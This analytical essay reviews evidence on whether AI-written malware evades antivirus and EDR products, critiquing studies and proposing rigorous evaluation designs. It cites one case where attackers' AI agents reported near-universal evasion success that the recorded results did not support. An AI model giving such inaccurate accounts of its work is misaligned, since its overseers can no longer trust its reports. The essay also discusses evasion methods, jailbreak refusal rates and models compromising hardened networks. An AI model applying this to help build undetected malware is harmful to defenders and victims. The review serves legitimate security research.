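*MalFusion* (Sri Shaila G and Faloutsos, 2024) tested such a script on malware for small internet-connected devices such as routers. The script made simple edits to the malware's source code without using AI. For one type of processor, an average of 25.4 of VirusTotal's 71 engines flagged the original programs, compared with 2.5 for the edited ones. The results were almost the same for a second type of processor and for a second set of malware.

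The engines thus missed the edited files about 96 percent of the time on average, a higher rate than the 89.92 percent in He and colleagues' study. But they had already missed the original programs 64 percent of the time, so the edits explain only part of the 96 percent.

The same researchers also tried a compiler that obfuscates programs as it builds them, but it didn't change the average number of detections. A short script reduced detections from 25 to 2.5 without a language model. If the researchers had rewritten the malware with a language model instead, got the same reduction, and used only the compiler as a baseline, they could have credited the model with all of it.

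Within two weeks of the upload, the average number of engines that flagged the edited files rose from 2.5 to about 20, so the timing of scans can substantially distort a comparison on VirusTotal.

Researchers cannot take a baseline directly from either experiment. Zhu and colleagues scanned their files in 2019 and note that the sample was small and contained only ransomware. Sri Shaila G and Faloutsos compiled 13 programs in many versions, so their hundreds of files are not independent tests. They also infer from the design of their edits that the programs still worked. Still, in both experiments, switching between two ordinary methods changed the result by more than the gap between a language model and an older tool in most published comparisons.

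### A person with the same time

He and colleagues conclude in their abstract that someone with "minimal technical expertise" and ordinary language skills could use a model to get malware past static scanners. This is a claim about uplift, but they report no trial with beginners. Their own software altered the files, and they ran the experiment on a server with two expensive graphics processors.

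They did publish their code, so a beginner could try to run it. A beginner could also download several of the older tools, which need no language model, but these are not easy to use. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports that its specialist team had to replace outdated components, fix bugs and restart programs that froze. A language model that helps a beginner through such problems could provide considerable uplift that evasion rates don't measure, even if the resulting malware is no more evasive than before.

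A fair test would give two groups of similar skill the same malware, detector and number of hours. Both groups could use ordinary tools and the internet, but only one would have a language model. The difference in how many working, evasive files they produced would be the model's uplift for people at that skill level. The uplift could differ for beginners and experts, because an expert may already have a script that does the job, while a beginner may fail without help.

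A model's result can also depend on human work. In *LLMalMorph*, an expert spent 13.67 hours repairing the model's code. In a matching control, the same expert would spend that time working with a text editor and an ordinary obfuscator instead. The study has no such comparison, so its results don't show whether the model saved the expert any time.

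## What happens against complete security products and in real attacks?

Most of the high evasion rates in published studies come from tests against static scanners or research classifiers. Outflank, a company that simulates attacks on its clients' networks, tested AI-written malware against Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a complete product that combines antivirus software with EDR. In Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* (2025), a little more than 8 percent of the time, a language model trained for the task produced working malware that raised no alerts.

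### A test on protected computers

The model wrote loaders, which are small programs that start another program, in this case a remote-control tool. Outflank checked whether each loader compiled, then ran it on a computer without security software. Only if the remote-control tool contacted Outflank's server did the loader move on to a new virtual machine with Defender for Endpoint installed, where the test system opened the file as a user would.

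This is a better check than comparing system calls, because it tests whether the malware achieved its purpose.

The 8 percent appears to be a share of all attempts, including loaders that failed to compile or run. If so, the evasion rate among working loaders was higher. For example, it would be about 16 percent if half of the attempts had produced a working loader.

Both figures are far below the 88 percent in Unit 42's 2024 study and the 89.92 percent average in He and colleagues' study, but the tasks differed as well as the detectors. Those studies altered existing malware, while Outflank's model had to write a working program. Saha and Shukla's models also wrote whole programs, and about 23 percent of their attempts produced an undetected file. But they used different models and a weaker check that the programs worked, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of a complete product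 either. Isolating it would require a static scan of the same loaders, which Outflank doesn't report.

General-purpose models did much worse than the specialised one. The best that Outflank tested were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. According to OODA Loop's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (2025), Outflank's Kyle Avery told Dark Reading that Anthropic's model succeeded less than 1 percent of the time and DeepSeek's less than 0.5 percent. Claude's loaders compiled almost as often as the specialised model's but fell behind at the later stages, so most of its gap can't be explained by refusals to write malware, which are common among commercial models.

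An attacker can also try more than once. Outflank found that generating eight loaders for each request raised the success rate substantially. If each loader had an independent 8 percent chance of success, at least one of the eight would succeed about 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.92⁸). The real chance is probably lower, since loaders written for the same request have a lot in common. The attacker would also have to run the loaders on a computer with the same product to find out which ones raise no alerts. Those tests could alert the vendor.

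A loader that raises no alerts is only the start of an attack. The intruder's next steps, such as copying files or moving to other computers, would give the product more chances to detect the intrusion. However, the 8 percent figure excludes loaders that raised only low-severity alerts, which a busy security team might ignore.

Outflank trained the model to evade this one product, so the result is weak evidence about others. The experiment also has no baseline from people or ordinary tools. Outflank sells its own evasive tools and could have run the same test on them. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that a specialised model beat general ones, but not that it beat the methods attackers already had.

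### Twelve samples on customers' computers

Security vendors can also look for AI-linked malware on the computers they protect. Unit 42 collected 405 samples for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) from its company's sandbox service, VirusTotal and published research. It found 12 of them, or 3 percent, on customers' computers, and all 12 had raised alerts. Unit 42 concluded that "the AI component does not evade detection", a much broader claim than its data support.

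The records from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025, so they were 14 months old when the study came out. Unit 42 doesn't say when each of the 405 samples first appeared. If attackers released any of them after June 2025, those samples could not have been among the 12, and the 3 percent would be too low.

Unit 42 identified each sample by its hash, so a slightly altered copy on a customer's computer would not have matched. This is a serious limitation in a study of AI, because a language model makes it easy for an attacker to give each victim a different version.

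All 405 samples were also already known malware. Unit 42 searched its file records separately from its alert records, so a known sample that had raised no alert should have shown up, and none did. This result is meaningful but covers only known files, because a vendor can't count its failures to detect malware that nobody has identified.

The AI connection is weak for some of the 12 samples. Unit 42's list contains eight builds of FunkSec, though the text of the study mentions only seven. FunkSec is ransomware, and several researchers believe its developer had help from a language model. The builds share code and date from the first week of January 2025. The other four samples each belong to a different family. One was a fake recipe app, and Unit 42 included another because attackers had delivered it alongside lures that used AI brands. Detecting such files shows little about whether AI-written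 code is harder to catch.

Even if all 12 samples had been AI-written, catching every one would not rule out a fairly high miss rate, because the sample is so small. If a product misses a share *m* of such malware, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent samples is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The FunkSec builds are so alike that the 12 samples may amount to only five independent tests, one for each family.

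| True miss rate | Chance of catching 12 out of 12 | Chance of catching 5 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 37% | 66% |
| 20% | 7% | 33% |
| 40% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 90% | less than 0.001% | 0.001% |

A product that missed 8 percent of AI-linked malware, about the rate in Outflank's experiment, would catch all five families two times out of three. Unit 42's result is therefore compatible with Outflank's, but not with a miss rate near 90 percent, at least for known malware of this kind on computers running this company's product.

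The fake recipe app is the most informative of the 12 about evasion. It reached more than 50 organizations and set off more than 9,600 alerts. Static detection missed it at first because it had an apparently legitimate digital signature. Other checks then found it suspicious, and the product blocked it based on a verdict from the company's cloud sandbox. Unit 42 reports that it never ran successfully on a protected computer. A study that used only a static scan could have counted this file as a successful evasion, even though the complete product stopped it. But it was the signature that got the file past static detection, and attackers used false signatures long before language models.

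The 12 out of 405 figure is the number of known files that turned up among one company's customers. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, treated it as evidence of how often AI-linked malware succeeds, but many of the other 393 files were demonstrations by researchers or samples that companies had used to test their own defences, so attackers may never have tried to use them.

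### Undetected files in malware collections

Arctic Wolf, another security company, reported a more alarming result from a much larger collection of 22,331 files. It found these files in malware repositories between February 2025 and February 2026, and all of them matched its rules for spotting signs of AI. When it collected them, 39 percent had no detections from signature-based antivirus software, and only 16 percent had 40 or more detections.

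The rules matched files that showed signs of AI, whether or not the files were harmful. Nearly four in ten matches came from rules that searched for emoji in code. Arctic Wolf selected only 92 files for manual analysis, so some of the undetected files could be harmless scripts uploaded to a repository. Others were failed attempts at malware. Several of the files that Arctic Wolf examined crashed at once because the model's code relied on a software component that doesn't exist.

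The 39 percent is therefore not an evasion rate for working samples, and Arctic Wolf doesn't say how many of the undetected files worked. It also gives no baseline, such as the share of undetected files among new scripts in the same repositories that showed no signs of AI.

Arctic Wolf also ran some of the malware in a laboratory against its own product, which blocked most of the samples before they ran and detected suspicious behaviour in later stages. The company has an obvious interest in this result and gives no exact rate, but the result is consistent with AV-Comparatives' tests, in which complete products stopped most of the files that static scans had missed.

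Only 1.4 percent of the files had links to known attackers or targeted attacks. The rules were more likely to find careless attackers, so this low share does not show that serious attackers rarely use AI. The malware analyst Lindsay Kaye told Zorz (2026), in the interview *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, that the neat comments typical of AI-written scripts disappear when a programmer compiles the code. As far as she knew, she had not taken apart any malware written entirely by AI in her current job. If an experienced analyst cannot be certain of that, automatic rules will probably miss a lot of AI-written malware too.

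Such counts may miss the more capable attackers. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* found that novices had limited success with AI, while advanced users built sophisticated tools. If skilled attackers also remove the signs of AI more often, collections like Arctic Wolf's will make AI-written malware look clumsier and easier to detect than it is.

Sophos, which monitors customers' networks and responds to attacks, reviewed 86 of its own cases for *Fake AI, real malware*. All were from the year to June 2026 and carried a tag for AI activity. Sophos confirmed 34 as real attacks involving AI, and its analysts added four from their own investigations. In 35 of these 38 cases, attackers had abused AI brands or products, usually by offering fake installers. They had apparently used AI to build their tools in only three cases.

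All three came from the four cases that the analysts added. The search for tagged cases found none, even though it covered a full year. If AI wrote the malware in a case but nobody looked closely enough to notice, the case would have been recorded as an ordinary attack. Sophos's count is therefore a poor estimate of how common AI-written malware is, and it can't show how often such malware evades detection.

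### Evasion and speed in individual attacks

In one of the three cases, Sophos recovered the malware's source code and development history, which showed that a person had built a remote-control program with an AI coding agent. The attacker had broken into a financial company through a device that Sophos didn't monitor. When the program reached a monitored computer, behavioural detection flagged it. This is a single case, but the program's authorship is unusually certain, and it was used against a complete security product in a real attack.

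In another case, ransomware encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim couldn't read the demand. AI may have written the ransomware, although Sophos calls the evidence circumstantial. Malware can evidently do damage in a real attack even when part of it doesn't work.

The third case began with alerts from an unfamiliar computer that had registered under a customer's account. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes the laboratory analysts found there, where an attacker used AI agents to help develop and test malware against commercial EDR products. The attacker also had a computer without EDR as a control. Sophos linked the work to known ransomware and data-theft operations.

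The attacker had nearly 80 malware modules. The agents first reported that many failed, but after several rounds of changes they reported almost universal success. Sophos found that the recorded test results didn't necessarily support this, and it could not explain the discrepancy. Attackers' own evasion rates can therefore be unreliable too. Sophos has a commercial reason to doubt that its product failed, and it doesn't publish a success rate of its own, but the alerts that exposed the laboratory show that its product detected some of the files.

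Sophos concluded that AI sped up the development and testing, while people directed the work. Huntress, another security company, took a similar view of an intrusion on June 3, 2026. According to Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, an attacker logged in with stolen credentials and ran an AI-written script that listed the network's users and computers. About half an hour later, the attacker deployed a tool for copying data out.

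Huntress argues that signatures work poorly against such scripts because each one is new. It doesn't report scanning this script with any antivirus engine, so it is inferring evasion from novelty. Mascellino (2026), in *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack*, went further and wrote that signatures were "useless against it". A script just written by a person would be equally new. System administrators also collect lists of users and computers for legitimate reasons, so a static scanner might have let the script through anyway.

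The attacker doesn't seem to have been trying to hide. Huntress describes the script as noisy and the whole attack as favouring speed over stealth. The attacker left in a made-up server name that the model had supplied as an example, and Huntress reconstructed the script from the system's logs. The case is better evidence that AI can quickly provide a custom tool to someone with modest skills than that AI-written malware can evade detection.

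Other companies also tend to warn about evasion and speed together. Kaspersky (2026) expects AI to let attackers develop and adapt malware faster and more cheaply. According to Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026), Kaspersky also warned that rewriting malware with AI makes it "harder to detect", but the article gives no detection rates. One of Kaspersky's two examples of AI-assisted malware is FunkSec. Most of the samples that Unit 42 found on customers' computers were FunkSec, and all the samples were detected.

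HP made the stronger claim that low-effort attacks made with AI "are slipping past enterprise defences", in a press release that appears in Digital Reviews' *AI supercharged script kiddy threats*. HP has data from millions of computers that run its security software, so it may see attacks that other vendors miss. But an example of malware that got through doesn't show how many similar files were stopped, just as Unit 42's 12 detections don't show how many were missed.

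Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most serious of these cases. An espionage group that Anthropic links to the Russian state used AI agents to check whether security products were detecting its malware. If so, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the detections stopped, and the group then used it in real operations. The group's targets included more than 20 organizations, among them government ministries and defence companies.

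The agents kept working on the malware until it was undetected, so every finished version was undetected by definition. Anthropic doesn't name any security product or report how many attempts the agents needed, how often they stopped without succeeding, or how long the rebuilt malware stayed undetected. It could see how the group used its model, but it had no antivirus software on the victims' computers.

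The group's successes don't fill this gap. It stole much of the email by tricking people into giving it access to their cloud accounts, which doesn't require getting a malicious file past a scanner. Some of its malware was also designed to stop security updates on victims' computers, which suggests the group still expected new signatures to catch its tools.

The case is much better evidence about speed. Espionage groups have long rebuilt their tools after detection, but the work took time. If a vendor needs ten days to detect each new version and people need another ten to rebuild the tool, the group has an undetected tool half the time. If AI cuts the rebuilding to one day, the group has one for 10 of every 11 days, or 91 percent of the time, even though each version evades detection for no longer than before.

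These numbers are invented, and Anthropic publishes no real figures to replace them. It writes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can develop them. Vendors can also speed up. If AI helped the vendor in this example detect each new version in one day, the group would again have an undetected tool half of the time.

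## Do the published tests understate what current models can do?

Tests can exaggerate a model's ability, but they can also understate it, which evaluators call under-elicitation. Researchers who use an old model, give it only one try or don't let it see whether its code runs may record failures where a better setup would have succeeded.

Under-elicitation can't have lowered the highest evasion rates by much. The method from He et al. got 98.62 percent of files past MalConv, so a perfect model would have scored only 1.38 percentage points higher. The test is so easy that a far more capable model would score about the same.

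Tests that found low success rates could understate current models' abilities by more than tests that found high ones. About 23 percent of Saha and Shukla's attempts produced an undetected program, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded less than 1 percent of the time in Outflank's test against a complete security product. Both results are from 2025, and a newer model might do much better on either test.

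### Old models and refusals

Saha and Shukla used small models, as did *LLMalMorph*. These models are convenient for researchers but a poor guide to what the strongest models can do, and the strongest models have improved quickly.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks progress by the length of the cybersecurity tasks that the best models complete 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a pace that would increase it about 34-fold in two years. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done significantly better than the trend. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 offensive security challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

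These challenges differ from rewriting malware, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set. A newer model will probably rewrite malware better than an older one, but confirming that requires a test.

Refusals can make a more capable model score lower. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get a model to give help it is supposed to withhold, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. A researcher who tested the public versions of both might therefore get less malware from Astra, even though it is the stronger model.

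Suppose a model refuses 91.5 percent of requests for malware and produces a working, evasive sample for 60 percent of the rest. The success rate is 5.1 percent (0.085 × 0.6) if the researcher counts refusals as failures, and 60 percent if the researcher excludes them. The lower figure describes what an ordinary user would get from the public model. The higher one is closer to what someone could do with a model without safeguards, although the requests the model accepts may be the milder ones.

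Evaluators have to choose one of these rates or report both. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI attacks on simulated company networks, left 12 trials out of Claude Opus 4.7's success rate because the model refused to continue. Partial refusals, such as the safer script that GPT-5 gave Netskope, are harder to handle because they can be mistaken for failed attempts. Refusals don't explain all of the low scores, though, since Claude did write most of the loaders that Outflank asked for.

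### More attempts, larger budgets and feedback

The result of a single attempt is a poor measure of what an attacker who can try again could do. Liu and colleagues gave each model three attempts at every task. GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, performed best. The last column of the table shows what its success rate would have been if every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success.

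| Task | Average of three attempts | Success in any of three attempts | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into web applications | 16.1% | 28.2% | 41% |
| Spreading through an internal network | 31.7% | 43.9% | 68% |

Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points in both cases, much less than if the attempts were independent. A model solves some tasks nearly every time and fails others however often it tries. The same is probably true of malware, so the 49 percent estimate for eight of Outflank's loaders is likely much too high.

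A test may also stop a model before it can finish, because evaluators usually limit the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens made about 8 percent of the tasks newly solvable. At the higher limit, the average run cost around $10, which even a poorly funded attacker could afford.

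AISI estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could reliably complete tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With a limit of 50 million, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models usually gain more from high limits than older ones do, so a test with a low limit can miss much of the progress between them. The paper adds that results at low limits are still useful because they show what people with few resources could do.

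The benefit of a larger budget also depends on whether the model can check its work. AISI found the strongest gains in areas such as coding and cybersecurity, where an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) can run its code and correct mistakes. It expects weaker gains where feedback is missing, delayed or unreliable.

The academic malware studies made little use of this ability. In *LLMalMorph*, an expert repaired the code. He and colleagues' model could respond to feedback only by picking another item from its menu. An agent with the same feedback could study why a sample had failed and write something new.

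A test without feedback from the detector probably understates what an agent could do for attackers who own a copy of the product, like the ones whose laboratory Sophos uncovered. Whether to allow feedback therefore depends on which attacker the researchers want to study.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

Evaluators now test the strongest models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. These tests address much of the complaint about old models and small budgets, but most of them don't measure evasion.

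AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a cyber range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The range had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. AISI therefore said it couldn't be sure that the model could attack well-defended systems, and it planned ranges with monitoring, endpoint detection and live responses to intrusions.

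AISI's next major result came in December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised a much better protected network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's designers had not deliberately left any route for an attacker, and the models found one without human help.

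Constantin (2026) reports 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. If the model's true success rate were 75 percent, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3 percent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The rate applies only to this network, though, and a different design might be harder to break.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them better initial access than intended. The network was small, entirely on-premises and without recent security updates. It ran automated endpoint protection, but no security team was monitoring it, and neither people nor AI systems responded to the intrusion.

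The result is still strong evidence of offensive ability. The models designed experiments, combined what they learned from different systems and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this to the same extent on its earlier ranges. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168.

It is weaker evidence about evasion. The models evidently overcame or avoided at least one automated defence, the endpoint protection. But a run counted as a success if the model took control of the target, however many alerts it raised. The median run also took 15.4 hours, and a real company's security team would have had that long to notice the intruder. The better starting access may also have spared the models some steps that would have given them away.

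Zero Energy may understate the models in other ways. Zorz reports that better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results. The success rate was already perfect, so any improvement would have to be lower cost, greater speed or success on a harder range.

### Tests with antivirus software and defenders

Liu and colleagues' test is more relevant to evasion. It has eight simulated networks with 156 machines in total, and four of the networks are defended. Some of these run antivirus software that blocks common attack files. On others, an AI system watches for suspicious activity and reacts to it.

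When antivirus software removed a malicious file, the agents could change the file and quickly regain access. Liu and colleagues conclude that simple signature-based blocking is often not enough against such attackers. What is new is that an agent notices the detection and responds to it during an attack, with no person involved.

The same agents were noisy, repeatedly entering honeypots (decoy systems meant to expose intruders) and leaving warnings in the logs. The success rates measure how many machines an agent compromised, so they combine evasion with everything else an intruder has to do. A model that compromised 31.7 percent of its targets may have evaded the antivirus software at a different rate.

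*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI attackers performed on the same networks with and without defenders. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker reached every goal when nobody defended and none against the most effective defence. In a military scenario, it went from taking all 16 machines to none. On a simulated company network, it took 45 percent fewer machines and advanced at a third of the speed when defenders were present.

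Detection accounts for only part of this effect, because the defenders also fixed weaknesses in the machines. The study didn't include a comparison in which defenders could only watch and respond, so we can't tell how often they stopped the attacker by noticing it. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, whose model was one of the defenders, so the company had an interest in showing that AI defence works.

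On the company network, that model detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but then failed to replace compromised passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. An attacker can therefore succeed without avoiding detection.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* provides a more direct result on detection. AISI used AI agents to look for security flaws in a copy of its own research platform. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity, while a more advanced monitoring system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other credentials and unexpected network traffic.

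Both monitoring systems faced the same agents, so much of the difference here came from the monitoring. The agents' stated goals did not include staying hidden, and the basic system may have been unable to recognise this kind of activity, so its lack of alerts is poor evidence of stealth. AISI also gives no baseline from a person with the same access. The exercise tested the misuse of access within a cloud system, not malware, so it gives no evasion rate for files.

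AI developers' safety frameworks may also treat evasion as only one part of a wider ability. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. This definition does not mention detection. A model could meet the first condition with attacks that any defender would notice, though the second would probably require some stealth if the target had a good security team.

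### Does skill at attack predict evasion?

The best reason to expect better attackers to be better at evasion is that many of the samples in published studies failed because they were broken. The share of attempts that produce working, undetected malware is

share that work × share of working samples that evade detection.

Suppose again that half of Outflank's loaders worked and 16 percent of those raised no alerts, for an overall rate of 8 percent. A model with better general coding ability might get 95 percent of its loaders to work. Even if those loaders were no harder to detect, the overall rate would nearly double, to about 15 percent (0.95 × 0.16).

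Better attackers may also improve the second share. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses about protected systems, tested them and revised their tools. An attacker with a private copy of a security product could use the same method to find out what the product detects. The espionage group in Anthropic's report used agents in roughly this way.

In Outflank's experiment, however, a specialised model beat the leading general-purpose models by a wide margin, which suggests that evasion depended heavily on training for that task. Those general-purpose models are now old, so it would be valuable to repeat the test with current ones. If current models matched the specialised model without special training, that would be good evidence that general skill carries over to evasion.

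The noisy agents in Liu and colleagues' test are another reason for doubt. Most attack tests reward a model for reaching its goal and don't penalise it for setting off alerts. A model can therefore do very well by trying many things quickly, which is a bad way to stay hidden. It might behave differently if it were told to stay hidden or scored on stealth, so the noise could be a result of under-elicitation.

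A model can also do well at one security skill and poorly at a related one. In a study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the smaller model achieved none of the attacker's goals on one set of networks, yet it defended those networks as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did. Attack and evasion are more closely related than attack and defence, but the result is still a reason not to treat cybersecurity as a single ability.

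Lack of feedback is probably the biggest obstacle to evasion in a real attack. A programmer can see at once that a program has crashed, but an attacker may not know they have been detected, because a security team may watch an intruder quietly before it acts. An agent that has practised against its own copy of a product still can't see how the victim has configured it, or what other monitoring is in place. AISI found that extra effort helps less when feedback is poor, which suggests that evasion will improve more slowly than attacks where success is easy to check.

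The outcome also depends on how people respond to the alerts. In simulated attacks described in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026), a human team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency got into both organisations it tested. A water facility quickly detected and isolated the attackers, while a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. An AI attacker could likewise be caught within minutes in one organisation and go undisturbed for days in another.

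Current models would therefore probably write working malware more often than the low published rates suggest, especially when they can test repeatedly against the product they have to evade. There is much less basis for predicting how often they would stay hidden from an attentive security team. Zero Energy's perfect success rate doesn't measure this, because no security team took part.

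## What would a rigorous evaluation have to include?

Researchers who test AI-written malware may want to know whether a model can produce it alone, whether it helps beginners or experts, or whether it makes the work cheaper. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer another. In a rigorous evaluation, researchers would therefore choose their question before testing starts, because it determines what to compare and count.

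| Claim | Compare with | Count |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do it alone | An ordinary tool running without human help | Working, undetected files per attempt |
| It helps beginners | Beginners with the internet and ordinary tools | Beginners who succeed within the time limit |
| It helps experts | Experts with their usual tools | Experts who succeed, and the hours they need |
| It lowers the cost | The cheapest existing method | Money and labour per working, undetected file |

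AMTSO's *The Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018) similarly requires antivirus tests to use methods that fit their purpose and to base their conclusions on the results. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide to automated AI tests, also covers objectives before procedure.

Researchers also need to specify the attacker, including whether the attacker has a copy of the security product and how many tries are realistic. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers and found that more than half at least partly neglected how an attacker might exploit the system. Every paper had at least three of the ten faults they looked for. Many of those papers present detectors, so the faults tend to exaggerate how well defences work. They can also exaggerate the success of an attack in a study of evasion.

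### Malware that still works

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) lists what researchers should specify when they alter real programs to evade a detector: which changes the attacker can make, what behaviour must stay the same, whether the result would look normal to a human analyst, and whether routine processing before the scan would undo the changes.

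Unchanged behaviour is especially hard to establish, because no general procedure can determine whether two programs always behave alike. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore count a variant as equivalent to its original if the two give the same result on every test in a given set, so the reliability of this definition depends on the quality of the tests.

Researchers should write the tests before they see any variants and base them on the harm the original malware does. Someone outside the team should then run them without knowing whether a language model or an ordinary tool altered each file. Otherwise, a researcher who hopes for a high evasion rate may pass doubtful variants.

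The original files need checking too. Košinár and three colleagues at the antivirus company ESET complain in *AV Testing Exposed* that often more than 10 percent of the files in a test collection are unsuitable because they are broken, harmless or borderline. Vendors have an interest in disputing files they missed, but independent testers sometimes agree with them. In one test described in AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test*, vendors disputed 38 files and the laboratory accepted 25 of the objections. All 38 did something suspicious, so the disagreement was about borderline files rather than broken ones.

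AMTSO's *Suggested Methods for the Validation of Samples* (2009) recommends confirming that a sample works, meaning that it shows malicious activity. Whether it does depends partly on the test computer. Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, in *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, point out that a keylogger, which records what a user types, needs somebody to press keys. Other malware needs more time or a connection to its server. If an original does no harm under the test conditions, we can't learn anything from a variant that also does no harm there.

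### Complete products and harmless files

A test of one component can't show what a whole product would miss. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2008) describes running live malware on a computer as more realistic than a static scan, because it mirrors what happens to a victim. The product should be current and run with the settings real customers use. AMTSO asks testers to publish the versions and settings, how they obtained and updated each product, and when they ran the test.

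A drawback of testing current products is that they keep changing. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Testing In-the-Cloud Security Products* (2009) explains that testers can't freeze a product that relies on its vendor's servers. They therefore can't repeat a test later under the same conditions.

Researchers should therefore test the originals, the model's variants, the ordinary tool's variants and the harmless files in the same session. They should also randomize the order of the files, so that what vendors learn during the test doesn't put either method at a disadvantage.

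If the model gets feedback from one product, researchers should also test the finished files on held-out products that don't share its engine. Feedback from the tested detector inflates the evasion rate in much the same way as what Arp and colleagues call data snooping, in which a system is developed using information that would not be available in practice. They found data snooping at least partly present in 73 percent of the papers they reviewed. But they also recommend testing defences against attackers who adapt to them, so the rate with feedback is worth reporting too.

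Every test also needs harmless files, some untouched and some altered by the same methods as the malware. Testers can use the untouched files to measure how often the product raises false alarms, and the altered files to check whether it recognizes malware or only reacts to signs of alteration.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem, because most files are harmless. Arp and colleagues give the example of a detector that catches 99 percent of malware and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless files. If harmless files outnumber malicious ones by 100 to 1, the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones.

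The harmless files should come from the same kinds of sources as the malware. Arp and colleagues trained and tested a well-known Android detector on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores, and it missed 3.6 percent of the malware. When they took the malware from Google Play too, it missed 15.4 percent, even though nobody had disguised anything. A Google Play web address was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

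### A 70 percent evasion rate, step by step

A rigorous evaluation needs a matched baseline so that researchers don't credit the model with something a simpler method could do. Arp and colleagues found that a simple statistical model outperformed a neural network at finding software flaws on the same data. In an evasion study, the baseline should be the best ordinary method available to the attacker the claim is about. It should get the same originals, feedback, human help and number of attempts as the model. Researchers should fix that number in advance, because extra attempts alone can raise the evasion rate.

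In this invented example, an engine scans 100 malicious files and flags 80 of them. A language model then rewrites all 100. The engine flags 30 of the rewritten files, all made from the 80 originals it had flagged.

| What the researchers count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All rewritten files that the engine missed | 70 ÷ 100 | 70% |
| Missed files whose originals it had flagged | 50 ÷ 80 | 62.5% |
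| Those that also still work | 30 ÷ 80 | 37.5% |
| Working, undetected files from an ordinary tool | 25 ÷ 80 | 31.25% |
| The model's advantage over the tool | 5 ÷ 80 | 6.25 percentage points |

The headline evasion rate would be 70 percent, although the model did only 6.25 percentage points better than a tool attackers already had. The 70 missed files include 20 that the engine had missed from the start and 20 that no longer work.

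Even the advantage of five files could be luck. Both methods worked on the same 80 originals, so only the originals where one succeeded and the other failed help show which method is better. Suppose the model alone succeeded on ten originals and the tool alone on five. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 30 percent of the time. If the split were five to zero, the chance would still be about 6 percent.

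If the split were ten to five in every 80 originals, researchers would need about 375 originals to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the model's advantage at the usual 5 percent significance level. A study of 80 can rule out a huge advantage but can't reliably detect a small one.

The example also doesn't show how much time and money each method takes. If an attacker could make the files in an hour with the model but needed a week with the ordinary tool, the model would matter even if the evasion rates were identical. A study would have to record the fees and working hours for both methods, including time spent on failed attempts.

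### Why 618 variants can count as about 20

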